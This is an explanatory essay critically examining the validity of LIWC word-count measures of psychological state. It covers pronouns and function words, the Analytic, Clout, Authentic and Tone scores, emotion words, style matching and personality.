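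Generative AI has made it much easier to draft a word list. Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, describe software in which an AI model proposes the words and experts check them. They argue that researchers hold text measures to a lower standard than questionnaires, usually checking only whether the scores match human labels. One of the checks they want is for content validity, meaning whether a measure covers the full range of ways people express something. Content validity can conflict with internal consistency. Dropping the unusual words from a loneliness list may raise its alpha, but the list will then miss people who describe their loneliness in unusual ways.

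### What outsiders can check

Users can see which words LIWC counted in their own texts, which is how Hunter and Grant found that in some categories barely half of the counted words belonged there. But the LIWC-22 dictionary is proprietary, and LIWC's *End User License Agreement* forbids users to modify the program or its components, reverse engineer them or use them for derivative works. A critic who thinks some words on the sadness list are wrong therefore can't publish a corrected list.

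The test corpus is also private, so outsiders can't recalculate the published alphas or try the equal-length test on the same texts. Such checks would be useful because some figures in the 2015 manual are inconsistent. The manual reports using about 181,000 text files, but the collections it lists add up to about 118,000. It gives the uncorrected alpha for anger as .07 in the text and .16 in the table. These are probably harmless slips, but only the makers can say which numbers are right.

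The four summary variables are even harder to check. LIWC's makers call the formulas proprietary but say users can work them out from the research articles behind them. According to LIWC's release notes, until October 2024 a bug made the summary scores depend on which other categories the user had selected, so two laboratories analyzing the same texts with the same version could have got different Analytic scores. In January 2025, the makers also moved a racial term to different categories in the dictionary. If a paper gives its method only as "LIWC-22", readers can't tell whether either change affects its results, so authors should report the exact release they used.

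## Pronouns and other function words as signs of psychological state

According to UT Austin News' *Word Choice Detects Everything from Love to Lies to Leadership* (2011), Pennebaker's research had shown that words work like fingerprints and can give away a person's relationships, honesty and rank. Pennebaker published a book that year called *The Secret Life of Pronouns*, and most of the words he had in mind were function words. Three of LIWC's four summary variables grew out of this research: Analytic, Clout and Authentic. (The fourth, Tone, compares positive words with negative ones.)

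### The case for style over topic

Function words are easy to measure because they are common in every text. The 500-word Facebook sample from Eichstaedt and colleagues had 56 pronouns and 11 negative emotion words. In another 500 words from the same source, chance alone would typically shift the pronoun count by about 7, or 13 percent, and the emotion count by about 3, or 30 percent. The researcher with the thousand diarists could expect roughly 22 pronouns in a 200-word entry, enough to rank everyone, but most entries may contain no anxiety words. Function word rates are also easier to analyze statistically because they roughly follow a bell curve across people, while the rates of most content words bunch up near zero, with a few heavy users far above.

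The second part of the argument is that function words depend less on the subject than content words do. A letter about a lawsuit and a letter about a holiday share few nouns, but both need articles and prepositions. The third part is that people hardly notice function words. Chung and Pennebaker ask their readers to guess how often "a," "an" and "the" appeared on the previous page. These words made up 6.6 percent of the chapter, compared with 4.0 percent of normal speech. Chung and Pennebaker expect that few readers could have said whether the rate was high or low.

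They also argue that function words take social skill. Someone who says "he gave her the ring" rather than "a ring" assumes that the listener knows which ring. Their neurological evidence for this is weaker. People with damage to Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, speak haltingly and often leave out function words, and the frontal lobe also supports social behavior. But the frontal lobe has many other functions, and the effects of brain damage are weak evidence for why one healthy speaker uses more articles than another.

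Experiments give better support. Tausczik and Pennebaker cite a 1975 study in which people who filled in a questionnaire in front of a mirror used more words like "I" and "me" than people without a mirror. The questions were the same, so the mirror presumably changed what people paid attention to. A shift in attention is the standard explanation for most pronoun findings, including the link between "I" and depression. On this account, pain and self-consciousness turn people's attention to themselves, so they use "I" more often.

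Some of the other evidence in the same review reflects topic more than psychological state. Political ads that praise a candidate use more "I" and "we," while attack ads use more "he," "she" and "they" because they are about the opponent. Counting pronouns therefore partly measures whom a text is about. This is much less of a problem with articles and prepositions.

Some links between pronoun use and physical health have held up poorly. Chung and Pennebaker describe a 1978 study of people with the hard-driving "Type A" personality, which researchers then thought raised the risk of heart disease. Those who used "I" more had higher blood pressure. In a later study that followed people over time, self-references did not predict who developed heart disease.

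### How genre and task set the rates

The rival explanation is that people use function words as the occasion requires. Chung and Pennebaker's own archive of about 96,000 texts shows how strong this effect is. The figures are percentages of all words:

| Kind of text | "I" | "the" | "you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemotional essays about an object, event or routine | 2.63 | 3.99 | 1.45 |
| Essays about emotional events | 5.75 | 3.18 | 0.32 |
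| Novels, newspapers, poems and lyrics | 1.04 | 4.93 | 0.70 |
| Diaries and personal stories | 5.35 | 2.98 | 0.84 |
| Conversation, interviews and speeches | 4.47 | 2.77 | 1.93 |

The first two rows matter most because they match the two kinds of essay that researchers assign in writing experiments. Being told to write about feelings more than doubles the use of "I." To a psychologist who didn't know the instructions, the emotional writers would look far more self-absorbed than the others, although the instructions might be the only difference between the groups.

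Chung and Pennebaker discount this explanation by pointing to the wide range of texts. That range rules out a quirk of any one genre, but people in different states of mind may still choose different things to write about in every genre. For example, a lonely blogger may tell more personal stories than a contented one. The pronouns would then still predict loneliness, but as a sign of what the person chose to write, and the link would weaken if everyone wrote on the same topic.

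### Analytic

The Analytic score comes from *When Small Words Foretell Academic Success* (2014), by Pennebaker, Chung and colleagues. They ran LIWC on more than 50,000 admissions essays by 25,975 students who later enrolled at a large state university. Each student wrote two essays, averaging 558 words, on topics such as people or events that had shaped them.

The researchers took eight categories of function words and used principal components analysis, a technique that looks for one weighted sum of several measures that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. They found a sum that captured 35 percent of the variance. Articles and prepositions raised it, and the other six categories lowered it. The weights turned out to be unnecessary, since simply adding and subtracting the percentages gave a score that correlated at .98 with the weighted one. They called the result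 the categorical-dynamic index, or CDI:

CDI = 30 + articles + prepositions − personal pronouns − impersonal pronouns − auxiliary verbs − conjunctions − adverbs − negations

The 30 is there only to keep most scores above zero. For the average applicant the sum is

30 + 6.83 + 14.71 − 10.88 − 5.03 − 8.25 − 6.41 − 3.90 − 1.04 = 16.0

High-scoring essays described objects, goals and plans formally, a style the researchers called categorical. Low-scoring essays mostly told personal stories about how things changed, a style they called dynamic.

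Based on the averages in the LIWC-22 manual, the CDI is about 31 for articles in *The New York Times* and about −6 for conversations. That gap of 37 points is nearly six times the standard deviation among the applicants, which works out at about 6.3 points from the published standard deviations and correlations. The applicants were a fairly uniform group, most of them near the top of their high school classes, and people in general would differ more. Even so, a researcher who compares Analytic scores from two different kinds of text will mostly be measuring the difference between the kinds of text.

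LIWC doesn't report the CDI itself. It converts each summary variable to a percentile from 1 to 99, using the area under a normal curve, and the conversion is not public. The published Analytic averages are 87.6 for the newspaper articles and 9.5 for the conversations. If Analytic is a plain percentile of the CDI, these figures and the corresponding CDI averages imply a reference average of about 14 and a standard deviation of about 15. These estimates are rough because the average of many percentiles is not quite the percentile of the average.

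The conversion compresses the ends of the scale. On the reconstructed scale, a rise of one CDI point adds about 2.7 to the Analytic score of a text in the middle and about 1.4 to that of a typical newspaper article. If an editor cuts pronouns at the same rate from a blog post and a news story, the blog post's Analytic score will rise about twice as much. Researchers who care about the size of a change can avoid this by computing the CDI from the eight category scores, which LIWC does report.

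### Does Analytic measure thinking?

Students with higher CDI scores tended to get better grades. The correlation was .20 in the first year of college and .18 in the fourth, and it was positive in all eleven of the university's undergraduate colleges, from engineering to nursing. The makers of LIWC take this as evidence that the score reflects formal, logical and hierarchical thinking.

Grades correlated at only .12 with articles and .04 with prepositions, the two categories that are supposed to signal complex, abstract thought. They correlated at −.21 with auxiliary verbs such as "is" and "have", so counting that one category would have predicted grades as well as the whole eight-part index did. The clearest pattern is that students with higher grades used fewer of these verbs, which are common in storytelling.

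The CDI also correlated at .25 with scores on the SAT, the standard college entrance test, and at .22 with parents' education. SAT scores and class ranks, which the university already had, together explained 21.9 percent of the variance in first-year grades. Adding the CDI raised this to 23.0 percent, and entering the eight categories separately instead added about 2 points. Pennebaker and colleagues correctly describe this as a 5 to 10 percent improvement in the model. That is a respectable result for essays that relatives and teachers had probably helped to revise, but it would rarely change a decision about an individual applicant.

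Nor is it clear how far the score belongs to the person and how far to the essay. The same student's rates in the two essays correlated at only .28 on average. The researchers call this equivalent to a reliability of .76, but that figure fits the Spearman-Brown formula only for a sample eight times as long as one essay. The students wrote two, and for two the formula gives

2 × .28 / (1 + .28) = .44

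A student who told a story in one essay and laid out a plan in the other would produce this sort of instability. The low reliability also means that the correlation with grades understates the link between grades and a student's habitual style, if there is one.

The researchers advise against using the index in admissions, because students would soon take courses in function words to beat it. The advice is sensible, but it seems to conflict with the claim that function words are hard to control. Probably both are right in different settings. Few people can monitor their use of "a" and "the" while they talk, but a writer revising a draft can replace "I have always been interested in" with "an interest in." The claim is therefore much stronger for speech and quick messages than for polished prose.

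### Clout

Clout is LIWC's score for the confidence and social standing that people display. It relies on five studies of how members of small groups reveal their relative rank, reported by Kacewicz, Pennebaker and colleagues (2014) in *Pronoun Use Reflects Standings in Social Hierarchies*. Higher-ranking people focused on others and lower-ranking people on themselves. According to The American Scholar's *The Powerless I*, people of high status said "I," "me" and "my" less often and "you," "we" and "us" more often. The pattern appeared in real emails, such as those between a student and a professor, and also where the researchers had assigned the status themselves. The assigned cases count against the idea that people who already talk that way simply rise to the top.

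These findings don't show that rank affects pronouns through attention, however. People of different rank might use different pronouns because they have different things to talk about. In *I am more concrete than we*, speakers in three archival data sets and two experiments who used more concrete language also used more "I" relative to "we." A leader's job often involves abstract talk, such as what the group should aim for, while a subordinate reports what he did on Tuesday. Similarly, a student who emails a professor usually wants something, and a request for an extension is mostly about the person who needs it.

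LIWC also counts "we" as a first-person plural when it means "you," as in a manager's "we need this by Friday." Hunter and Grant argue more generally that LIWC tries to infer both form and function from the same count, whereas a discourse analyst would look at how the word is used in the exchange.

Körner, Overbeck and colleagues (2023), in *The language of power*, tested Clout outside conversation. In their first study, 200 people wrote short descriptions of themselves and rated their own sense of power, and strangers rated the writers after reading the descriptions. The writers' own sense of power correlated at .04 with Clout and at .08 with "I" words. The correlation for "I" words is in the wrong direction, though both are small enough to be chance. With 200 people, the true correlation for Clout could plausibly be as high as about .18, so a weak link is still possible.

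The strangers judged the writers' confidence far better than the Clout formula did. The average rating from each writer's several readers correlated with the writer's own at .50, and a single reader's rating correlated at .36. The texts therefore contained signs of confidence that the formula missed. The use of tentative words such as "maybe" was a somewhat better predictor than Clout, correlating with the writers' own ratings at −.17, and at −.28 in a second study in which 200 working people described their jobs.

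Clout correlated at .18 with the prestige that readers attributed to the writers. It may therefore reflect how a writer comes across more than how powerful the writer feels, although the second study found an even weaker correlation with prestige.

A self-description addressed to nobody in particular has no higher- or lower-status party, so none of this is a failed replication of the 2014 studies. The task also makes everyone write about themselves, so their use of "I" reveals little. But LIWC prints a Clout score for any text, and users apply it to tweets and speeches that resemble Körner's self-descriptions more than they resemble a group at work. According to LIWC's guide, Clout differs from the program's power category, which tracks attention to status. A confident leader may pay little attention to status.

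### Authentic and the detection of lies

The third score began as a way to detect lies. According to LIWC's guide, the formula comes from a 2003 paper called *Lying Words*, by Matthew Newman, Pennebaker and two colleagues, and from later studies of deception that Pennebaker summarized in his 2011 book. In the 2003 experiments, the researchers had some people lie and others tell the truth, and compared their word use. They reasoned that liars distance themselves from their stories and have less mental capacity for complicated ones, so they should use fewer words like "I" and fewer words that draw distinctions.

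LIWC's makers now say the score has less to do with deception than with self-monitoring, meaning how much people filter what they say. Prepared speeches and socially cautious texts score low, while politicians with few inhibitions and relaxed conversations between close friends score high.

The new interpretation fits the examples better than the old one, but it brings back the problem of genre. An honest eulogy written out the night before would get a low score, and a practiced liar chatting with friends would get a high one. The column in LIWC's output is still called Authentic, so a user who doesn't read the guide could easily take a low score as a sign of dishonesty.

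Even a formula that could detect lies would be hard to use on individuals, because most statements are true. Suppose a formula correctly classifies two-thirds of lies and two-thirds of true statements, and 100 of 1,000 insurance claims are false. It would flag about 67 of the false claims and 300 of the honest ones, so more than four in five flagged customers would be telling the truth. An experiment in which half of the participants lie hides this problem, because about two in three of the people flagged would be lying.

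People also lie in different ways in different settings. A suspect giving a false alibi has to invent a story, while a student defending an opinion she doesn't hold does not. There is no particular reason to expect a pronoun pattern found in one case to appear in the other. Any lie detector based on a fixed formula has this weakness, but it is more serious here because use of the words in the formula varies so much with the task.

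### Language style matching

Pronouns and articles can also show how alike two people sound. Language style matching compares the two speakers' rates in each category of function words. If one uses a category at rate *a* and the other at rate *b*, the match is

match = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b + 0.0001)

The tiny constant prevents division by zero when neither uses the category. A match of 1 means identical rates, and a match near 0 means that only one of the two used the category at all. The overall score is the average over eight or nine categories, depending on the version. Here are three of them for an imaginary couple:

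| Category | Maya | Tom | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal pronouns | 14% | 10% | .83 |
| Articles | 5% | 7% | .83 |
| Negations | 1% | 3% | .50 |

The average is .72. Maya and Tom differ by two percentage points on both articles and negations, but the difference in negations lowers the score much more because negations are rare. In a short exchange, one extra "not" can noticeably lower the overall score.

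Molly Ireland, Pennebaker and colleagues applied the measure to couples in *Language Style Matching Predicts Relationship Initiation and Stability* (2011). Pairs of speed daters whose styles matched more closely were more likely to both want to meet again. In a second study, dating couples whose instant messages matched more closely in style were more likely to still be together three months later.

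These results are striking because people on speed dates don't consciously track their use of articles. But two people can match without influencing each other. Based on the averages and standard deviations that Pennebaker and colleagues published for the college applicants, two applicants picked at random would have an average match of about .87 over the eight categories. They had never met, but they sound alike because they were writing the same kind of essay. A couple's score of .85 therefore means little without knowing what strangers would score in the same kind of conversation.

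Text length also affects the score, because random variation in short texts pushes the two people's rates apart. The same couple will tend to score higher on 2,000 words than on 200. People who like each other presumably send each other more messages, and this alone could make happy couples look better matched. The problem is smaller for speed dates, which last a fixed time. Researchers can deal with both problems by pairing each person's messages with those of someone else's partner, trimmed to the same length, and checking how much higher the real couples score.

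Matching may also be good for some purposes and bad for others. Two people in a furious argument can match closely, as when both say "you never" and "I always," and the formula would give them a high score.

### A breakup on Reddit

A person's own earlier writing is a better standard of comparison than other people's, because it removes lasting differences in background and habit. Seraj, Blackburn and Pennebaker (2021), in *Language Left Behind on Social Media ...*, made this comparison for 6,803 people who had posted about a breakup on Reddit. They collected 1,027,541 posts from the two years around the breakups, including posts on other subjects.

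People's language began to change about three months before the breakup, changed most in the week it happened and returned to normal about six months afterwards. They used more "I" words, more "we" words and more words about thinking, and their Analytic scores fell. The same pattern appeared among 5,144 people going through a divorce and 51,357 people facing other kinds of upheaval. Those who kept posting about the breakup for longer were less well-adjusted a year later, but this doesn't show that posting hurt them, since people who are having a harder time probably have more to post about.

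Genre could explain this pattern, since people who are leaving a partner will tell stories about it, and stories have low Analytic scores and many pronouns. Seraj and colleagues partly answer this objection. They found the same pattern in the months around the breakup when people posted to Reddit groups unrelated to relationships, such as groups about video games. Some of those posts may still have mentioned the breakup, but this is probably the best evidence in this literature that function words can follow a state of mind when the setting stays much the same.

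It is weaker evidence for any particular interpretation of the words. Seraj and colleagues take the rise in "we" as a sign of collective focus, but LIWC counts the same word as a sign of rank in its Clout score and as a sign of the need to connect in its affiliation list. A person about to leave a partner may also just have more to say about what the couple did.

The shift in language three months before a breakup would be hard to use as a warning to couples. A million posts from 6,803 people over two years is about one and a half posts per person per week, so most individuals would show no clear trend amid the ordinary variation between posts. The study also started from people whose relationships had ended. To use the shift as a warning, researchers would have to start from people who are still together and find out how many show it because of an exam, an illness or a new job, and the study's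 results for other upheavals suggest that many would.

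## Emotion words and what people feel

Emotion words seem to give much more direct evidence of feelings than pronouns, which are indirect evidence at best, because someone who is sad can write "sad." A count of emotion words can be right or wrong about the text, about readers' impressions, and about the writer's feelings. Suppose a diarist writes, "We had a lovely time at Mum's," and LIWC counts "lovely" as a positive word. The count is right about the text if the sentence expresses pleasure, as it seems to. It is right about readers' impressions if they sense pleasure too, though a sister who was there might suspect the diarist was being tactful. It is right about the diarist's feelings only if the diarist enjoyed the visit.

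According to the LIWC-22 manual, emotion scores correlate with people's reports of their own feelings at between .05 and .40, with an average of about .15 to .20, and with judges' ratings of the text at .15 to .30. The scores therefore typically account for 2 to 4 percent of the variance in reported feelings and 2 to 9 percent of the variance in judges' ratings. The weak correlation with judges' ratings is more surprising, because the judges read the same words that LIWC counts.

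### Finding emotion in a text

McDonnell, Owen and Bantum (2020), in *Identification of Emotional Expression With Cancer Survivors*, tested whether LIWC can find the emotion expressed in a text, regardless of what the writer felt. They used 165,754 words that 63 women with breast cancer had written in an online support group. Two trained coders marked the words that expressed an emotion, leaving out physical complaints such as exhaustion after chemotherapy. The coders agreed well, with a kappa of .80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

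McDonnell and colleagues then compared the emotion words the coders marked with those that three versions of LIWC counted. Sensitivity is the share of the coders' emotion words that LIWC also counted. Precision is the share of LIWC's emotion words that the coders also marked.

| Category | Sensitivity, 2015 version | Precision, 2015 version | Precision, 2001 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All emotion | 90% | 27% | 33% |
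| Positive emotion | 93% | 21% | 26% |
| Negative emotion | 81% | 37% | 50% |
| Anxiety | 88% | 50% | 64% |
| Anger | 70% | 38% | 36% |
| Sadness | 86% | 38% | 39% |

The coders marked 1.8 percent of the words, or about 3,000, as emotional. The 2015 version of LIWC found about 2,700 of these, but it counted about 10,000 emotion words in all, so roughly 7,300 were words the coders had not marked. LIWC correctly ignored 95.5 percent of the unemotional words, but there were so many of them that the remaining 4.5 percent far outnumbered the real emotion words.

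LIWC's dictionary nearly tripled in size between 2001 and 2015. The larger version found more of the emotion but also made more mistakes, and McDonnell and colleagues concluded that the 2001 version came closest to the human coders. The comparison somewhat favors the 2001 version, because the coders sorted words into its categories. The precision figures are probably too low overall, because the coders looked for the word that best captured the emotion in a sentence. In "happy and grateful", for example, LIWC may have counted two emotion words and the coders only one.

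LIWC did better in a second check. In *The Language of Well-Being*, Sun and colleagues (2020) report that three people looked at 1,000 uses of its emotion words in context and judged about 30 percent of them to be wrong. Typical errors were words used in another sense and stems that matched too many words. The results of the two checks probably differ because they tested different things. "Great" in "that's a great idea" is a positive word in its usual sense, so it would pass the second check, but a coder looking for expressions of emotion might leave it unmarked.

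Some writers also produce more of these miscounts than others because they say "great" and "pretty good" more often. When most of the counted words express no emotion, differences between two writers' scores may mostly reflect such habits.

### Everyday speech and Facebook posts

Sun and colleagues tested whether LIWC scores follow people's moods. Students at Washington University in St. Louis wore a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes for about a week. Four times a day they also reported how happy they had been during the past hour, and most of them reported their negative emotion as well. The researchers transcribed the students' recorded speech from the three hours around each report, an average of 177 words. This produced 1,579 pairs of transcripts and reports from 185 students.

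The researchers compared each student with himself or herself and found that students who used more positive words than they usually did felt no better than usual. On a scale that reads much like a correlation, the link between positive emotion words and positive feelings was 0.00, with a margin of error of about .06 either way. The results were similar for negative emotion, anxiety, anger and sadness words. The largest of the ten links was .04, well within the range of chance.

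This null result could have meant that the students' reports were worthless, so the researchers had other assistants listen to the recordings and rate how the students seemed to feel. These ratings correlated with the students' reports at .37 for positive emotion and .16 for negative emotion, so the reports contained some information. The LIWC scores hardly correlated with the assistants' ratings either. The negative ratings correlated at .07 with negative emotion words and .09 with anger words, and no category correlated reliably with the positive ratings.

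The assistants had an advantage over LIWC because they heard laughter and tone of voice. LIWC also had few emotion words to count, but this helps explain its weak results for anxiety more than for positive emotion, which is a far more common category. Even so, the number of words in the transcripts was a better indicator of mood than any of the emotion lists. Students felt happier when they talked more, with an association of .20.

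Facebook posts allow a fairer comparison between LIWC and human judges, because both assess the same text. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into ...?*, combined four studies in which young adults reported their feelings throughout the day. The emotion words in the 311 participants' Facebook posts neither predicted how they felt nor were predicted by it. Judges' ratings of how emotional the posts were did predict participants' feelings in every analysis, so the posts contained information about feelings that the word counts missed.

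Both studies concern changes within one person, which a researcher needs to detect when following a diarist from day to day. A score that misses those changes could still help to tell cheerful people from gloomy ones. The evidence for this is better but still weak. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) reports correlations of only .1 to .2 between emotion words and a measure of emotion among 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users. With few exceptions, the correlations were just as low among people who said they often expressed their emotions online.

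Sun and colleagues also list earlier studies that compared people with one another, using diaries, Facebook posts, stories about a trauma and other texts. Negative emotion scores had a significant link in the expected direction in 14 of 26 comparisons, and positive emotion scores in 8 of 24. In one study of 22 people, those who used more positive words about their trauma were angrier. Some of the failures to find the expected link are weak evidence because the studies were small. A study with 22 participants would detect a true correlation of .2 only about one time in seven.

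But the gap between positive and negative words also appears in larger studies. In *Sharing feelings online*, Settanni and Marengo (2015) studied 201 adult Facebook users in northern Italy. Users with more depression and anxiety used more negative emotion words, but neither condition was related to how often they used positive ones. One likely reason is that people use positive words out of politeness. They write "love the photo" and "have a good one" in any mood, while fewer social customs call for negative words.

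### Why unhappy counties used happier words

Researchers often hope that errors in single texts will cancel out across millions of texts. Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, tested this with more than a billion tweets from 2009 to 2015. They scored the tweets from 1,208 US counties and compared the results with 1.73 million answers to a Gallup survey on well-being.

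People were less satisfied with life and less happy in counties where they used more positive emotion words (correlations of −.21 and −.13, respectively). Negative emotion words were more common in unhappier counties, as expected.

"Lol," "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of all the positive emotion words, and all three were more common in counties with lower well-being and lower incomes. When the researchers removed them from the list, the correlation with happiness rose from −.13 to .13. They chose the words after seeing the results, so the new correlation is not an independent test, and it accounts for less than 2 percent of the variance. But removing three words reversed the direction of the correlation, so the list as a whole is clearly not measuring happiness.

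The errors were systematic, so they did not cancel out. Poorer and richer counties differ in how people tweet as well as in how satisfied they are. For example, "love" might make up 1.2 percent of happy people's words and 1.0 percent of unhappy people's in a poor county, but 0.7 and 0.5 percent in a rich one. Within each county, happy people use the word more, but the county that uses it more is the less happy one. Collecting more tweets would only make that misleading result more certain.

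Some of the negative words were misleading in a similar way. People in happier counties used more words like "frustrating," "embarrassing" and "critical," which Jaidka and colleagues think are more typical of older and better-educated people. When they controlled for income and education, some of the misleading correlations disappeared. They also compared LIWC scores with survey answers from 2,321 individual Facebook users and found that the correlation between positive emotion words and well-being was positive, as expected, but only .04.

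### What narrower lists can fix

All these studies used the 2015 dictionary or an older one. LIWC-22 separates emotion from tone, which should improve the precision of the emotion scores, because many of the 7,300 words that the coders had not marked were probably words of praise or blame.

LIWC-22's narrower list of positive emotions will not remove every problem. The manual gives "good" and "love" as typical words in the list, so two of the three words that misled Jaidka and colleagues are still there. "Love" still counts the same in "I love him" and "I'd love a coffee." Hunter and Grant's check of LIWC-22 also suggests that errors of meaning remain common.

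Because the new lists match fewer words, they also do worse on short texts. If the students in Sun's study used anxiety words at the average rate in the 2015 norms, nearly three in five of their 177-word samples would contain none. About four in five would contain none at the LIWC-22 rate. Researchers can't use a score that is usually zero to track a mood that changes several times a day. Those who use LIWC-22 for emotion will need longer texts than before, or will have to combine a person's texts over weeks and give up on measuring daily changes.

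### The Tone score

Tone, the fourth summary variable, is higher for more positive texts. It comes from a 2004 study of online journals written before and after the September 11 attacks, in which Michael Cohn, Matthias Mehl and Pennebaker subtracted the percentage of negative emotion words from the percentage of positive ones.

Subtracting the percentage of negative words from the percentage of positive words hides how emotional a text is. Suppose a 200-word diary entry about a wedding has 12 positive words (6 percent) and 8 negative ones (4 percent), while an entry of the same length about a quiet Sunday has 4 positive words (2 percent) and no negative ones. The difference is 2 points in both cases, so if Tone depends only on the difference, the two entries will get the same score.

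A Tone score below 50 also doesn't necessarily mean that a text is negative, although LIWC's makers have told users that it suggests this. People usually write more positive words than negative ones. In the support group messages, the 2015 version counted 4.1 percent of words as positive and 1.9 percent as negative. An entry about changing a tire may contain neither kind, so the difference between its two percentages would be zero, which is lower than in an average text. Tone, like the other summary variables, is a percentile, so the entry would score below 50 even though nothing in it is negative.

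Studies of the older lists are more relevant to Tone than to LIWC-22's new emotion scores, because the new tone lists resemble the old emotion lists. They give reason for caution about Tone, because positive words have lower precision and weaker links to feelings than negative words. Positive words are also more than twice as common, so they probably account for more of the variation in Tone. Researchers who report the positive and negative scores separately can at least see which one is responsible for a result.

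### The Facebook experiment

In January 2012, Adam Kramer of Facebook and two colleagues changed what 689,003 users saw on the site for one week. They reported the results in 2014 in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*. One group saw fewer of their friends' posts that contained positive LIWC words, and another saw fewer that contained negative ones. For control groups, the researchers hid a similar share of posts at random. They then counted the emotion words in the users' own posts.

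Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and users who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. Kramer and his colleagues concluded that emotions had spread between people. *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, a later study of the same question, likewise says the experiment suggests that emotions can spread online without face-to-face cues. The experiment caused a public outcry, mostly because nobody had asked the users for their consent.

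The largest effect was only a fiftieth of a standard deviation, or about one fewer positive word per thousand words written. The participants wrote about 122 million words that week, roughly 180 each, so a typical user would have written one fewer positive word every five or six weeks. With so many participants, even an effect this small is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is much less clear that anyone's mood changed. Kramer and his colleagues never asked the users how they felt, and the words people post can change without a change in mood. Someone whose feed is full of birthday wishes may post one too, and someone who sees little good news from friends may think it tactless to boast about a promotion.

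The weak link between words and feelings makes the mood explanation harder to believe. Suppose that word scores correlate with mood at .1 and that hiding posts changed users' words only by changing their mood. A shift of .02 standard deviations in words would then require a shift of .2 in mood, which seems large for a slightly altered news feed. If the correlation is zero, as in the studies that followed people over time, the change in words is not evidence of a change in mood.

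A huge sample does not solve the problem. When Kross and colleagues simulated larger and larger samples of Facebook posts, the link between emotion words and reported feelings became statistically significant, but in three of their six models it pointed the wrong way, so that, for example, happier people would seem sadder. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) found that rain changed the emotional content of people's Facebook posts and those of their friends in cities where it was not raining. They are more careful about what such a study can measure, calling this contagion of "emotional expression," which a word count can support.

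### What could count against the measure?

LIWC's developers respond to the weak correlations with self-report by arguing that a questionnaire records what people say about their feelings, while the words they use in daily life are a form of behavior, and the two need not agree. People may not know how they feel, or may not want to say. In a 2015 study by Sean Wojcik and colleagues, conservatives reported more happiness than liberals, but liberals displayed more of it. It isn't obvious that the questionnaire is the more accurate measure in such a case. Sun and colleagues also accept that self-reports, bodily reactions and behavior typically agree only weakly, and that emotion words might reflect a part of emotion that people are not aware of.

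The reply is reasonable, but it makes the validity of the emotion scores harder to test. If a high correlation with self-report supports the scores and a low one only shows that self-report is something else, then no questionnaire result could count against them. The developers have not been consistent either, since poor matches with self-report were part of the reason they revised the emotion lists for LIWC-22.

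If the scores measure how people express emotion, and not how they feel, they should match the ratings of people who observe that expression. In the studies by Sun and Kross, human judges and participants agreed to some extent about the participants' feelings, but the word counts matched neither. If the self-reports had been inaccurate, the word counts should have matched the judges' ratings, and the self-reports should have matched neither. Sun's judges could hear the participants' voices, so one could still argue that they were rating a different kind of expression, but Kross's judges had only the posts.

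Sun and colleagues mention that emotion scores have predicted economic hardship, stock prices and the size of people's social networks. These results show that the scores can be useful for prediction, even if nobody knows why, but they don't show that the scores measure emotion. Wartime texts, for example, may contain more negative words because the writers are grieving or because they are describing a war, and the count is the same in both cases. A stronger test would choose in advance an outcome that depends on feelings and not on topic, such as how often people smile on video during a week when they all write about the same assigned subject.

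The researcher with the thousand diarists can run a test before relying on the scores. About 200 of the diarists could rate their mood each evening, and two people, or a language model given the same instructions, could read their entries and rate how the writer seems to feel. If the readers' ratings follow the diarists' moods and the LIWC scores don't, the diaries contain information about mood that the word lists miss. If neither follows the moods, the diarists may not be putting their feelings on paper, in which case a better word list would not help.

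## Personality and depression

A mood can change within hours, and few people write enough in that time for a word count to detect it. Personality traits last for years and depression usually lasts for weeks or months, so researchers can count a person's words over a longer period. Word scores should therefore work better for personality and depression than for moods.

### Word categories and the Big Five

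Most personality psychologists describe people by five broad traits, the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. People usually rate themselves on a questionnaire, though some studies also ask others to rate them. *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al., 2022) pooled 31 samples with 85,724 people and correlated both kinds of rating with 52 LIWC categories. The table shows the category with the strongest link to each trait.

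| Trait | Self-ratings | Observers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Long words, .11 | Length of text, .18 |
| Conscientiousness | Negative emotion, −.12 | Swearing, −.35 |
| Extraversion | Social words, .08 | Length of text, .31 |
| Agreeableness | Anger, −.14 | Swearing, −.39 |
| Emotional stability | Negative emotion, −.12 | "I" words, −.29 |

These figures are slightly higher than the raw correlations, because the researchers corrected for the unreliability of the personality ratings.

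The links between word categories and self-rated traits mostly make sense, but they are very small. On average, the categories together explained 5.1 percent of the variance in a trait. Predicting a trait from all the categories would typically give errors about 2.6 percent smaller than guessing the average for everyone.

According to Koutsoumpis and colleagues' supplementary tables, the nine function word categories explained 1.4 percent of the variance in self-ratings of personality, and the 37 content word categories explained 4.0 percent. Function words explained slightly more per category, but this falls short of their reputation as the best clue to character. Researchers can't learn much about one person from either kind of word.

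Newer versions of the LIWC dictionary did not produce stronger correlations with personality. Anger words, for example, correlated at −.16 with conscientiousness in studies that used the 2007 version and at −.04 in studies that used the 2015 version. The studies also differed in their participants and texts, so the dictionary may not be the cause of the weaker correlation.

### Why observers' ratings fit the words better

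The categories explained 38.5 percent of the variance in observers' ratings, more than seven times as much as in self-ratings. This is probably because observers in such studies often know a person only through the text or recording that LIWC also scores. If a stranger's blog is full of swear words, readers will probably judge the blogger disagreeable, and LIWC will count the same swear words. But when bloggers rate themselves, they think of years of dealings with friends and colleagues, most of which never got into the blog.

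If the self-ratings are accurate, observers give too much weight to some words. Swearing correlated at −.39 with observers' ratings of agreeableness but only −.10 with self-ratings. Observers also rated people who produced more words as more extraverted. Word count correlated with self-rated extraversion at .23 in the few samples of speech, but only .03 in writing.

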